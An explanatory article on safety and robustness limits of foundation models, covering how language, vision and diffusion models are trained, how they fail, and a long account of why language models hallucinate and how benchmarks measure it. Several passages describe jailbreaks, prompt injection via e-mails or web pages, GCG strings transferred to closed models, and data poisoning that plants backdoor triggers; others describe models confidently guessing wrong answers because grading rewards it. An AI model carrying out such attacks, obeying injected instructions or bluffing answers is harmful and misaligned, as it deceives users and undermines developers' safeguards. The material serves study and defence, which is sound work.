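# Safety risks and robustness limits of foundation models and generative AI

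## Foundation models, generators and the ways they fail

A foundation model is a large neural network that a developer trains once on broad data and then adapts to many tasks. The language models behind chatbots are the best-known kind. Vision-language models take images or video together with text and answer in text, while text-to-image and text-to-video generators produce a picture or a clip from a written prompt. Hospitals, law firms, schools and software companies now use these systems, and researchers now study how the systems fail. A chatbot can give a false date in a fluent sentence, and an image generator can draw an object that the prompt ruled out. A model can refuse a dangerous request but comply when the request is reworded, or it can behave normally until its input contains a phrase that somebody planted in its training data.

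Much of the vocabulary for these failures comes from adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learning systems and defences against them. The terms are hard to follow without some idea of how the systems work, because many of the weaknesses result from what a developer trained the model to do.

### Training a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the network and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it assigns a high probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of tokens x₁, x₂ and so on, the training loss is

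L = − Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is small when the model gives a high probability to the token that comes next. It does not measure whether the text is true, so predicting a widespread misconception lowers the loss in the same way as predicting a correct statement if both occur in the training text. To write text, the system draws a token from the predicted distribution, appends it and repeats.

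A model fresh from pretraining continues documents, and it may continue a request with a list of similar requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of good answers, and then applies reinforcement learning. In the common version people compare pairs of answers, the developer trains a second network (the reward model) to predict their preferences, and the language model then learns to produce answers y to prompts x that score well:

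maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here r is the reward, π is the model being trained, and π₀ is the model before this stage. The KL term measures how far π has moved from π₀, and β sets how strongly the objective penalizes that change. For mathematics and code, a program can often check the answer and supply the reward directly.

Refusals also come from post-training, in which the developer rewards the model for declining requests such as one for help with a weapon. The tendency to refuse is strong on requests that resemble the training examples, but no separate code enforces it, and the weights usually still contain the information needed for a harmful answer. An application also combines its own instructions, the user's message and any retrieved documents into a single sequence of tokens. Markers separate the parts, but the model has learned how to treat those markers only from examples.

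### Joining images to text

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example of a model that maps images and text into one space. It consists of two networks. One turns an image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and the other turns a caption into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million images with their captions. For each batch of images and captions the training procedure compares every image embedding u with every caption embedding v, and it pushes up the similarity of the true pairs relative to all the others. The loss for image i is

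− log [ exp(sim(uᵢ, vᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sim(uᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and τ is a scaling constant. A matching term runs from captions to images. After training, a user can classify a photograph without any further training by writing one caption per category and picking the closest.

The training objective rewards the networks for distinguishing the right caption from the others in the batch, and the objects mentioned are usually enough to do that. If no other caption in the batch mentions the same objects in a different number or arrangement, the encoder can ignore number and arrangement with little effect on the training loss. Two descriptions that mean different things to a reader can then get almost the same embedding.

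A vision-language model typically combines an image encoder of this kind with a language model. A small network converts the encoder's output into the format of word tokens, which the language model receives along with the user's question. The developer trains the combination on images with questions and answers. The language model cannot recover details that the encoder discarded, and it may fill the gap with what usually appears in such scenes. An attacker can alter either the image, where pixels can change by tiny continuous amounts, or the text, which changes by whole characters or words. According to *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a large survey of attacks on these models and of defences, researchers still poorly understand how a weakness in the visual part carries over into the language part.

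### Turning noise into a picture

Diffusion models became the dominant design for image generators in the early 2020s. To train one, the developer takes an image x₀ with its caption and mixes in random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

The number ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the step t increases, so the image fades into static. The network receives the noisy image, the step and an encoding c of the caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the system starts from pure static and repeatedly subtracts part of the predicted noise over a few dozen steps. Stable Diffusion, the open generator released in 2022 and used in much of the safety research, works on a compressed version of the image with about a fiftieth as many values, which a decoder then expands into pixels. Its original version used CLIP's text encoder to produce c.

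Left to itself, such a network follows the prompt only loosely. The usual remedy is classifier-free guidance, a technique that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced. During training the developer blanks out some of the captions, so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At each step of generation the system computes both predictions and combines them:

ε̂ = ε(xₜ, ∅) + w · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, ∅)]

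The symbol ∅ stands for the empty prompt, and the difference in the brackets is how much the prompt changes the prediction. With w = 0 the system ignores the prompt, with w = 1 it uses the ordinary conditional prediction, and with a larger w it exaggerates the prompt's effect. Suppose that at one position the network predicts 0.2 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A weight of 7.5, a common default for Stable Diffusion, gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45, far above both predictions. A high weight makes images match the prompt more closely but vary less, and at high enough values their colours become unnatural. Users can also replace the empty prompt with a description of what they do not want, which pushes the image away from it.

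Guidance amplifies the text encoder's output, including any mistakes. Ma and colleagues attribute some harmful or out-of-place images to this weakness, arguing that developers optimise diffusion models for pixels and include little language processing in the core design. The criticism fits early generators best. Many newer ones use much larger language models as text encoders, and some produce an image token by token, as a language model produces text. Video generators mostly extend the diffusion procedure to many frames at once, so they must also keep objects consistent over time.

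### Failures with and without an attacker

Models can fail in everyday work without an attacker, for example through hallucinations and bugs. A hallucination is output that is plausible but false, or that conflicts with the prompt or the input it should follow. Researchers in this area use "bug" to mean a class of ordinary inputs that can be described in words and on which a model repeatedly fails, such as prompts that contain a negation.

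Other failures require an attacker who supplies input to the model without changing the model itself. An adversarial example is an input altered deliberately, and usually slightly, to make the model err. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or e-mail, and a model that reads it follows them as if its user had given them. Attempts to extract memorised training examples also belong here because the attacker only sends queries, even though the weakness arose during training.

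An attacker can also act much earlier, by tampering with the data from which a model learns. This is called poisoning, and it can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. Developers collect much of their data from the open web, where anyone can publish, so the attacker may not need to break into any system.

The right way to measure a failure depends on its cause. When there is no attacker, the relevant measure is how often the model fails on the inputs people actually send. An attacker chooses inputs to cause a failure and can try many times. If each attempt works with probability p and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts works is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For example, 100 attempts with a 1% chance each have about a 63% chance of at least one success. A developer can therefore make a model more reliable for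 nearly everyone and leave it almost as easy to attack as before. Ordinary testing may miss a backdoor entirely because testers do not know the trigger.

These groups overlap. A generator that overlooks negations has a bug, but exploiting that bug to get a forbidden picture past a filter is an attack. Hallucination also fits more than one group. Ma and colleagues list it among the basic vulnerabilities of language models, alongside memorisation and exposure to harmful content, and leave open how far such weaknesses come from the models' internal mechanisms or from their training.

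### Threat models and success rates

A claim that a model is "robust" means little until someone specifies the attacker. Researchers do this with a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change, and wants. A threat model for an image classifier might assume that the attacker has the weights, can shift each pixel by at most 3% of its range, and wants the classifier to output any wrong label. One for a chatbot that reads e-mail might assume that the attacker cannot see the weights or the user's messages, can send one e-mail, and wants the system to forward a private file. A defence that works under one of these threat models may be useless under the other.

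Attackers have two main levels of knowledge about a model. An attacker with white-box access sees the architecture, the weights and the gradients. The gradients show how to change each part of the input to increase the model's error the most, so the attacker can compute an attack instead of guessing. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this kind of access to it. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, and has to work by trial and error or build the attack on a different model and hope it also works on the target.

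In practice, attackers combine white-box and black-box methods. Ma and colleagues classify GCG, an automated jailbreak method from 2023 that uses gradients to search for an effective string of text, as a white-box attack. But the targets in their table include GPT-4 and Claude 2, whose weights were never public. GCG's designers computed the strings on open models and then tried them on the closed ones. Keeping weights secret makes an attack harder, but it did not rule the attack out in this case.

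The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which an attack reaches its goal. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. If an attacker tries each of 100 harmful requests ten times and exactly one try per request succeeds, the rate is 10% per try and 100% per request. It can also be hard to decide what counts as a success. A program can check whether an image was mislabeled, but a chatbot's answer is open-ended, so researchers either search it for stock phrases of refusal or pass it to a judge model, which grades another model's output. A phrase search counts even a rambling, useless reply as a successful jailbreak if it contains none of those phrases.

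Ma and colleagues also object that the rate ignores severity. An attack that subtly shifts a consequential decision may not count as a failure. They want finer measures that also cover a model's ability to recover from a malicious input, and they suggest testing where possible in settings with a finite set of actions, where success is again a matter of fact. This approach suits agents, systems in which a model calls tools and acts on a user's behalf, better than chatbots that only produce text.

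### From spam filters to general-purpose models

The field began with junk mail. At a conference on spam at MIT in January 2004, John Graham-Cumming showed that one machine-learning filter could find out automatically which words to add to a message so that another filter would let it through. In the same year Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues analysed the contest between spammers and filters more formally. Many filters of the time were linear classifiers, which give each word a weight and add the weights up. A spammer who inserts enough words typical of honest mail can drag the total below the threshold without removing a single word of the advertisement. By 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues had drawn up a general taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, under the title *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*

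In 2013, Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks. Their results undercut the hope, which many researchers had held for some years, that more complex, non-linear models would resist such attacks. Christian Szegedy and colleagues then found the same weakness in the deep networks that had just transformed image recognition. They made the networks mislabel images by changing them too slightly for a person to notice. Their paper, circulated in late 2013 and presented at a conference in 2014, made adversarial examples a central topic of machine learning.

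All of these attacks targeted classifiers with a fixed list of answers. TextFooler and BERT-Attack, two early attacks on modern language networks from 2020, did the same. They swap words for near-synonyms until a program that sorts news or film reviews picks the wrong category. General-purpose models write, draw and increasingly act, so their attackers now usually want a particular harmful output, and defenders have to say which of countless possible outputs would be harmful. The older image research continues, though some of its leading figures doubt that the field is making progress.

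### How surveys divide the subject

*Safety at Scale* is probably the broadest survey of attacks on these models. It covers six types of model: vision foundation models, language models, vision-language pretraining models such as CLIP, vision-language models that answer in text, diffusion models, and agents. It distinguishes ten types of attack. Besides those already introduced, these include energy-latency attacks, which increase the computing time a model spends on an answer, and model extraction, in which the attacker copies a model by querying it.

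The survey has grown quickly, from 390 technical papers in an early version to 574 in the April 2026 revision, which lists 706 papers in all. Language models, diffusion models and agents account for 71.32% of the technical papers. Agents were among the six types from the beginning, but the title originally mentioned only "large model safety" and now includes "large model and agent safety". The book-length edition that Ma and colleagues published in September 2025 also has the longer title. The change reflects the risk that agents pose, since one agent can contain both a language model prone to jailbreaks and a vision model prone to adversarial images, and an error in either may lead to a purchase or a deleted file.

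By the survey's count, about 60% of the papers propose attacks and about 40% propose defences. These figures are best treated as rough, because their wording stayed the same while the collection grew by almost half. Other passages also appear to have been updated unevenly. One describes two defences for the Segment Anything Model, a network that outlines objects in images, but a later one calls the older of the two the only defence in existence. The evidence is also older than the revision date suggests, since most of the jailbreak studies in the tables used models from 2023 and 2024. It is still plausible that attacks outnumber defences. In the work on vision transformers, a standard type of image network, Ma and colleagues found that researchers had tested attacks on a wide range of datasets but defences mainly on ImageNet and CIFAR, two old collections of labelled pictures.

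*Safety at Scale* classifies risks by attack, which leaves no natural place for falsehoods that nobody provoked, and it covers hallucination mainly as an open question near the end. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, 2026), another survey, is organized by the quality that a model lacks. It has separate chapters on security and hallucination, alongside bias, privacy, uncertainty, distribution shift (the gap between training data and the inputs a model later meets), explainability and the detection of AI-generated content. The survey counts an output as a hallucination when the probability that it agrees with the input and with outside knowledge falls below a threshold. This definition includes falsehoods that someone induced on purpose as well as those that arose on their own.

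Treating these topics together shows how they are linked. Unfamiliar inputs make a model both overconfident and more likely to hallucinate. Training a model to resist attacks can worsen its performance for some groups of people, and a jailbreak can undo the post-training that kept a model from disclosing private data.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, offer another classification, based on the direction in which harm travels between data and models. Poisoning and jailbreaks belong to the same class because both use data to act on a model. Training-data extraction runs from model to data, model theft from model to model, and watermark removal from data to data. The scheme shows how some attacks are related, but it groups poisoning with jailbreaks even though they happen at different stages and need different defenses. Defenders can screen training data for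 poisoning before they train the model, but they have to counter jailbreaks while it is running.

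## Why language models state falsehoods

A pretrained model would still state falsehoods even if its developer removed every false sentence from the training data. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) from OpenAI and Georgia Tech trace the problem to two causes. Pretraining produces errors because some false statements look statistically just like true ones. Post-training leaves many of those errors in place because the tests developers compete on reward guessing. The researchers asked the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

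### Generating text and judging it

The account divides plausible strings into valid strings V and errors E. Training text follows a distribution p over valid strings only. The pretrained model is another distribution, p̂, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to strings in E.

Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a task that looks easier, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a string and must decide whether it is valid. Half of the test strings come from p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. Any language model can serve as the classifier: take the probability that it assigns to the string, and answer "valid" if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If err_iiv is the share of strings that this classifier gets wrong, then

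err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The proof treats the classifier's two kinds of mistake separately. When the classifier accepts a false string, the model must have given that string a probability above 1/|E|. The string makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, so the mistake adds at least twice as much to the generation error as to the classification error.

Suppose the threshold test rejects valid strings because the model gives each of them too little probability. If those strings make up 20% of the training text, and about 20% of the model's own output also falls below the threshold, then most of that output must be errors. Valid strings can account for very little of it, since there are at most |V| of them, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|. The term |V|/|E| covers this small valid part, and δ covers any mismatch between the two shares.

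Formally, δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, where A is the set of strings to which the model assigns a probability above the threshold. This is a weak test of calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. An auditor could estimate δ by comparing how often real text and the model's text fall in A.

Pretraining tends to make δ small. Suppose that strings in A receive 60% of the model's probability but make up 70% of the training text. Multiplying their probabilities by a number slightly above 1, and rescaling the rest, would then lower the training loss. δ is the slope of the loss with respect to that multiplier, so a model with a large δ has not finished training. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

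Birthdays give a numerical example of the bound. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is about 0.003. If the classifier errs on 10% of strings and δ is 0.01, the model's error rate is at least 0.2 − 0.003 − 0.01, or about 0.19, which means it states a wrong date almost one time in five. Counting "I don't know" as a second valid reply raises the ratio to 2/364 and barely changes the result. But a yes-or-no question has only one possible error, so the ratio is 1 and the bound falls below zero, where it no longer sets a minimum error rate.

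### Facts that appear only once

No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model cannot work out a birthday missing from its training data. To estimate how often this matters, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The share of examples that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next example will be new. If a sample has ten statements of birthdays, eight about Einstein and one each about two other people, then two of the ten occur only once, which suggests a 20% chance that the next statement will be about someone new.

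A calibrated model has to reserve about that much probability for birthdays it has never seen, and nearly all the dates it produces for them will be wrong. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are singletons, one should therefore expect the pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With sr for the singleton rate and N for the number of training examples, the full result for birthdays is

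err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

with a probability of at least 99%. The third term is about 0.12 for a million examples and 0.005 for a billion, so the guarantee has force only for large collections. It is also close to the best possible, because Kalai and colleagues construct a calibrated learner whose error rate hardly exceeds sr.

The idea comes from Kalai and Vempala (2024), who proved a similar bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* for models that write without a prompt and never abstain. They assumed that the training data contain no falsehoods, that false statements vastly outnumber true ones, and that nothing in the data makes one unseen statement more likely to be true than another. Their example is a post about who ate a tuna sandwich, where and why. If half of such posts appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should fabricate about half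 of its statements like this.

The bound does not explain errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about facts that follow from rules, such as which of two numbers is larger. Kalai and Vempala point out that most published articles appear repeatedly in reference lists and on institutional pages, so the invented references that made hallucination notorious need another explanation. They suggest that the model may lack the capacity to store so many titles.

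The result also does not make hallucination inevitable, because it applies only to calibrated models. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it is a badly calibrated model of language. Under the same assumptions about unseen facts, Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that giving up calibration is not enough by itself to prevent hallucination. Any model that gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, hallucinate to some extent, and collecting more data does not remove the problem. The database program avoids this because it never makes an unseen statement. However, the assumptions rule out any clue to which unseen statements are true, so the theorem covers facts such as birthdays but not conclusions that a model can infer from what it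 has read.

### Miscounted letters

Language models sometimes make errors even when the prompt contains all the information they need. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Two other assistants did no better, with answers as high as 7. An answer that contradicts the prompt is called an intrinsic hallucination, while an extrinsic hallucination, such as a wrong birthday, contradicts the training data or the outside world. Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given, because a system could check its answer against the text.

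Kalai and colleagues attribute the miscounting to a poor fit between model and task. The model receives "DEEPSEEK" as a few tokens, roughly D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spells the word letter by letter and reliably counts one D.

Trigram models, dominant in the 1980s, show the same problem in a form simple enough to prove. They predict each word from only the previous two. The beginnings "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so a trigram model must divide its probability between "her mind" and "his mind" in the same way for both. If those are the only choices, it will be wrong half the time on average, however much text it was trained on. A longer context solves the problem.

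Language models also state falsehoods because their training text contains them, because some questions are unlike anything in that text, and because some problems, such as breaking a strong cipher, are too hard for any practical computation. Post-training can correct some of these errors, especially common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

### Why guessing survives post-training

Post-training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when it is unsure, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading models discourages this. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, and abstaining earns 0. Because any chance of being right raises the expected score, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits its uncertainty.

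Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades chatbot answers on a ten-point scale, but its instructions may still place an honest abstention below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. They argue that separate hallucination tests do little to counter this, because a model that does well on them will lose points on all the other benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) describes a second source of pressure to answer confidently. People who compare answers during training often prefer a confident reply to a hedged one, and the reward model learns that preference.

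The proposed remedy is to deduct points for errors and to announce the deduction in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. An answer with probability p of being right then earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points (the 2025 preprint prints 2, which is a slip). The guess with a 30% chance of success now earns 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8, so the model should abstain, while an answer with an 80% chance still earns 0.2.

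Penalizing wrong answers is an old idea that the American SAT once used. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the confidence threshold for answering, and doing so in the benchmarks that developers already care about. Without a stated threshold, neither a cautious model nor a bold one can be called better, because each wins under some penalty. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) evaluates systems that search a collection of documents before answering. It deducts 4 points per error, which makes answering worthwhile only above 80% confidence, but it does not give the systems this threshold, so it measures how cautious the products are by default.

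The argument establishes that an incentive exists, but not how much hallucination the incentive causes. The 2025 paper contains no experiment in which changing the grading made a model more honest.

### Whether models respond to a stated penalty

Later experiments have tested parts of the proposal, with discouraging results for the simplest version. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, that a wrong answer would carry a penalty, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. The models still answered almost every question. Reminding them to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

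The researchers then asked each model how confident it was in its answers and discarded those that fell below the right threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score under high penalties from −0.54 to −0.09, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. The model's stated confidence therefore contained useful information that it had not used when deciding whether to answer. Even with this correction, it scored worse than a system that never answered, which would have scored 0. GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67% on these questions, far above its actual accuracy.

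A high abstention rate can also be misleading. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights each. Adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of t = 0.75. With that line in place, raising t from 0.5 to 0.9 should have made the models abstain more often, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. Moon also told the models the probability that a proposed answer was correct, so they only had to compare two numbers. They scored 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the rule and 1 means following it.

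Larger models may do somewhat better. Moon reports that the 2026 version of Kalai and colleagues' paper includes a case study of four frontier models, which abstained more often as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored lower than they would have by always abstaining. *I-CALM* (2026) tests whether stating payoffs makes deployed models more careful. According to Moon, it found that rewarding abstention had much more effect than penalizing errors.

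None of this refutes the argument from incentives, because a model that learned to answer under right-or-wrong grading might well keep answering when a prompt states a different rule. The evidence is mixed on whether training under the new rule would work. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for "I don't know" during reinforcement learning significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow particular confidence thresholds and found that it did not follow new ones consistently. Training seems able to make a model abstain more often, but it is less clear that it can teach a model to weigh its confidence against whatever threshold a user sets.

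### Can incentives supply grounding?

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive account altogether. A transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models, learns which tokens go together and has no independent access to the world. In their view, a low probability means only that the training text contains few similar passages, not that the model recognizes its own ignorance. The network must always produce a next token, so it fills gaps with whatever fits the context. It may learn to write "I don't know", but only as another phrase that suits certain contexts.

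As evidence, they cite their Licensing Oracle, a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and blocks any it cannot confirm. In tests on American rivers and on philosophers, no false answer got through. This shows that an external check can work where a reliable database exists. But it is weak evidence about incentives, because a filter that passes only confirmed claims will block false ones however the model was trained. The database program that Kalai and colleagues describe avoids errors in the same way.

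The criticism also addresses only half of the account by Kalai and colleagues, which attributes the origin of hallucination to the statistics of pretraining and uses incentives only to explain why it persists. Having to produce a token doesn't prevent a model from abstaining either, since "I don't know" consists of tokens. Abstention depends on whether a model has some usable signal of its own reliability, and several results suggest that it does. Wang and colleagues improved scores by using the models' stated confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that confidence influences the decision to abstain, although the wording of the instruction mattered. When GPT-4o was supposed to abstain below 100% confidence, 13 of 20 paraphrases of the prompt produced abstention rates above 80%.

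A model's confidence can reflect only what its training and prompt contain, so a model may be confident of a falsehood that is common in its training text. Penalizing guesses will not make it hold back in that case. Search can supply the missing evidence, but Kalai and colleagues note that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful.

### Proofs that error is unavoidable

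Mohsin and colleagues argue that no computable language model can be free of hallucination. Their first proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from set theory. They list all possible models as h₀, h₁, h₂, … and all possible inputs as s₀, s₁, s₂, …, then define the true answer to each input sᵢ as something other than what model hᵢ outputs, so every model is wrong about at least one input.

The construction defines the correct answers based on the models' answers. It does not show whether anyone would ask the question on which a given model fails, or how often failures occur. A second theorem extends the result to infinitely many errors per model, but its printed proof contains a mistake. The formula meant to return to each model repeatedly uses k mod (k + 1), which always equals k, so each model comes up only once. Using a list that repeats every model infinitely often would fix the proof.

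Another proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. If a model were wrong about only finitely many programs, adding a table of the correct answers for those programs would produce an algorithm that Turing proved impossible. Every model must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

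A model must state some falsehoods only if it has to answer every question yes or no. When asked whether a program stops, a model could run it for a fixed number of steps, answer "yes" if it stops, and otherwise reply that it does not know. It would leave many questions open but make no false statement. The theorems prove that no model can answer every question correctly, but they do not prove that every model must state falsehoods.

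Arguments from limited resources are closer to practice. A model of finite size cannot store unlimited unrelated facts, and the number of training examples needed to learn such facts grows at least in proportion to the number of facts. These limits agree with the singleton bound, and they also don't prevent a model from declining to answer.

### When the model knows the facts

In all of these accounts, models err mainly because they lack information or the means to use it. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) looked for errors that models make even when they have the facts. They wrote 2,925 descriptions, each of which fitted two similar scientists except for one detail that settled which was meant, and asked models to identify the scientist. They also tested separately whether the model knew the relevant fact about each scientist.

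Error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at a low reasoning setting, answered both factual questions correctly in 76% of cases but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. Across all the models, ignorance of both facts accounted for at most 5.5% of the errors. With the two scientists' profiles in the prompt, six of the eight model settings made no errors.

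More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% but GPT-5.2's only from 11.8% to 10.3%, and Gemini's rose slightly. Gemini helped write the questions, so its lead over the other models may not mean much.

Hu and colleagues attribute these errors to a conflict between what the prompt requires and the associations most common in the model's training data. For example, many models advise walking to a car wash 50 metres away, because short distances usually go with walking, and overlook that the car has to be there too. On 500 everyday questions of this type, error rates ranged from 3.6% to 36.4%. These errors are intrinsic hallucinations because the prompt contains the information the model needs.

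The evidence for the explanation is indirect, because the models' training data are not public and nobody could count the associations in them. Every model erred less often when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, so a simple preference for familiar names does not explain the errors. Hu and colleagues suspect narrower associations, such as those between a person and a particular prize or university.

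The experiment also made the models choose between two names, so it cannot show whether they would have abstained if allowed. A further test gives little reason to expect that they would. The researchers tried to detect wrong answers from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, by looking for signs of uncertainty, such as disagreement between repeated answers. These detectors scored between 0.53 and 0.58 on a measure where 0.5 is chance, because the model was often confident when it was wrong. A checker that compared the answers with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99. A penalty for guessing would reduce errors of this kind much less than giving the relevant source to the model or whoever checks it.

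## How hallucination is measured and reduced

A test can penalize guessing only if it counts wrong answers separately from refusals to answer. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark that does this, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law, health and software engineering. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models and publishes updated scores on its website. The models receive no documents and cannot search, so the test measures what they can recall. The prompt tells them to answer only if they are confident, and that it is better to abstain than to be wrong.

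### What the scores count

An automated system wrote questions from facts in authoritative publications, then revised or discarded unclear ones. For example, it narrowed a question about remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a 2020 Privy Council case. Each question has one short, exact answer, and a judge model marks every reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The heating value of coal coke, for instance, is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" counts as partly correct and "28.0" as incorrect.

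If c is the number of correct replies, i the number of incorrect ones and N the number of questions, then

accuracy = c / N

hallucination rate = i / (N − c)

index = 100 · (c − i) / N

Suppose one model gets 60% of the questions right and 30% wrong, and abstains on 10%. Its hallucination rate is 30/(30 + 10), or 75%, and its index is 60 − 30 = 30. A second model abstains more often, getting 50% right and 5% wrong and abstaining on 45%. Its hallucination rate is 5/(5 + 45), or 10%, and its index is 50 − 5 = 45, which is higher than the first model's even though it gets fewer questions right.

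The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than no answer, when it fails to give the right one. The bolder model had a rate of 75%, although only a third of its answers were wrong. Out of every 100 questions, it answered 60 correctly and 30 incorrectly and left 10 unanswered, so it gave wrong answers to 30 of the 40 questions it didn't get right. A model that got 95% of the questions right and guessed wrongly on the rest would have a rate of 100%.

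The index deducts one point for each error, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50% in the scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Users may want a larger penalty where errors do more harm. With three points off per error, the bolder model would fall to −30 and the cautious one only to 35. A model that refused every question would score 0 under any penalty, and Jackson and colleagues note that this score would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

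They also tested the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was difficult. The scores are therefore useful for comparing models, but do not show how often a model errs on everyday requests.

### Knowledgeable models that guess

In the first results, from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high reasoning setting) had the highest accuracy, 39%, with hallucination rates of 64% and 81%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% of the questions correctly but guessed less often. It led the index with a score of 4.8 and was one of only three models to score above zero. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest hallucination rate, 26%, but its accuracy was 16%, so it gave more wrong answers than right ones.

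Scores have since risen a great deal. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra first, with an index of 44. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, presumably because it could answer few of the questions correctly and declined nearly all of them.

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions on the same number of topics. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company dropped questions that had become too easy, removed the 600 it had already published, added new ones and corrected errors. Scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

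At the start of November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard with an index of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and an index of 46. These rounded figures imply that it got about 22% of the questions wrong, out of the 32% it did not get right, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The most accurate model again usually guessed when it lacked the answer, although Gemini 4 Carbon had nearly as much knowledge and guessed far less.

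Artificial Analysis also includes the test in its general ranking of models. The ranking therefore has the kind of penalty that Kalai and colleagues called for, but avoiding hallucination contributes only 5% of the total score, while accuracy contributes 10%.

### Faithfulness to a document

Recalling facts and reporting a document's contents faithfully are different skills, and models rank differently on them. Vectara, a company that sells search software, gives models documents to summarize and uses another model to look for statements the document does not support. On its August 2025 leaderboard, Vectara reported such statements in 1.4% of GPT-5's summaries and 4.8% of Grok 4's. Three months later, GPT-5 had a higher hallucination rate than Grok 4 on AA-Omniscience, which tests factual recall.

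Hallucination rates also depend on the documents used in the test. When Vectara switched to longer and more difficult texts in November 2025, GPT-5's rate rose above 10%. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without the name and version of the test.

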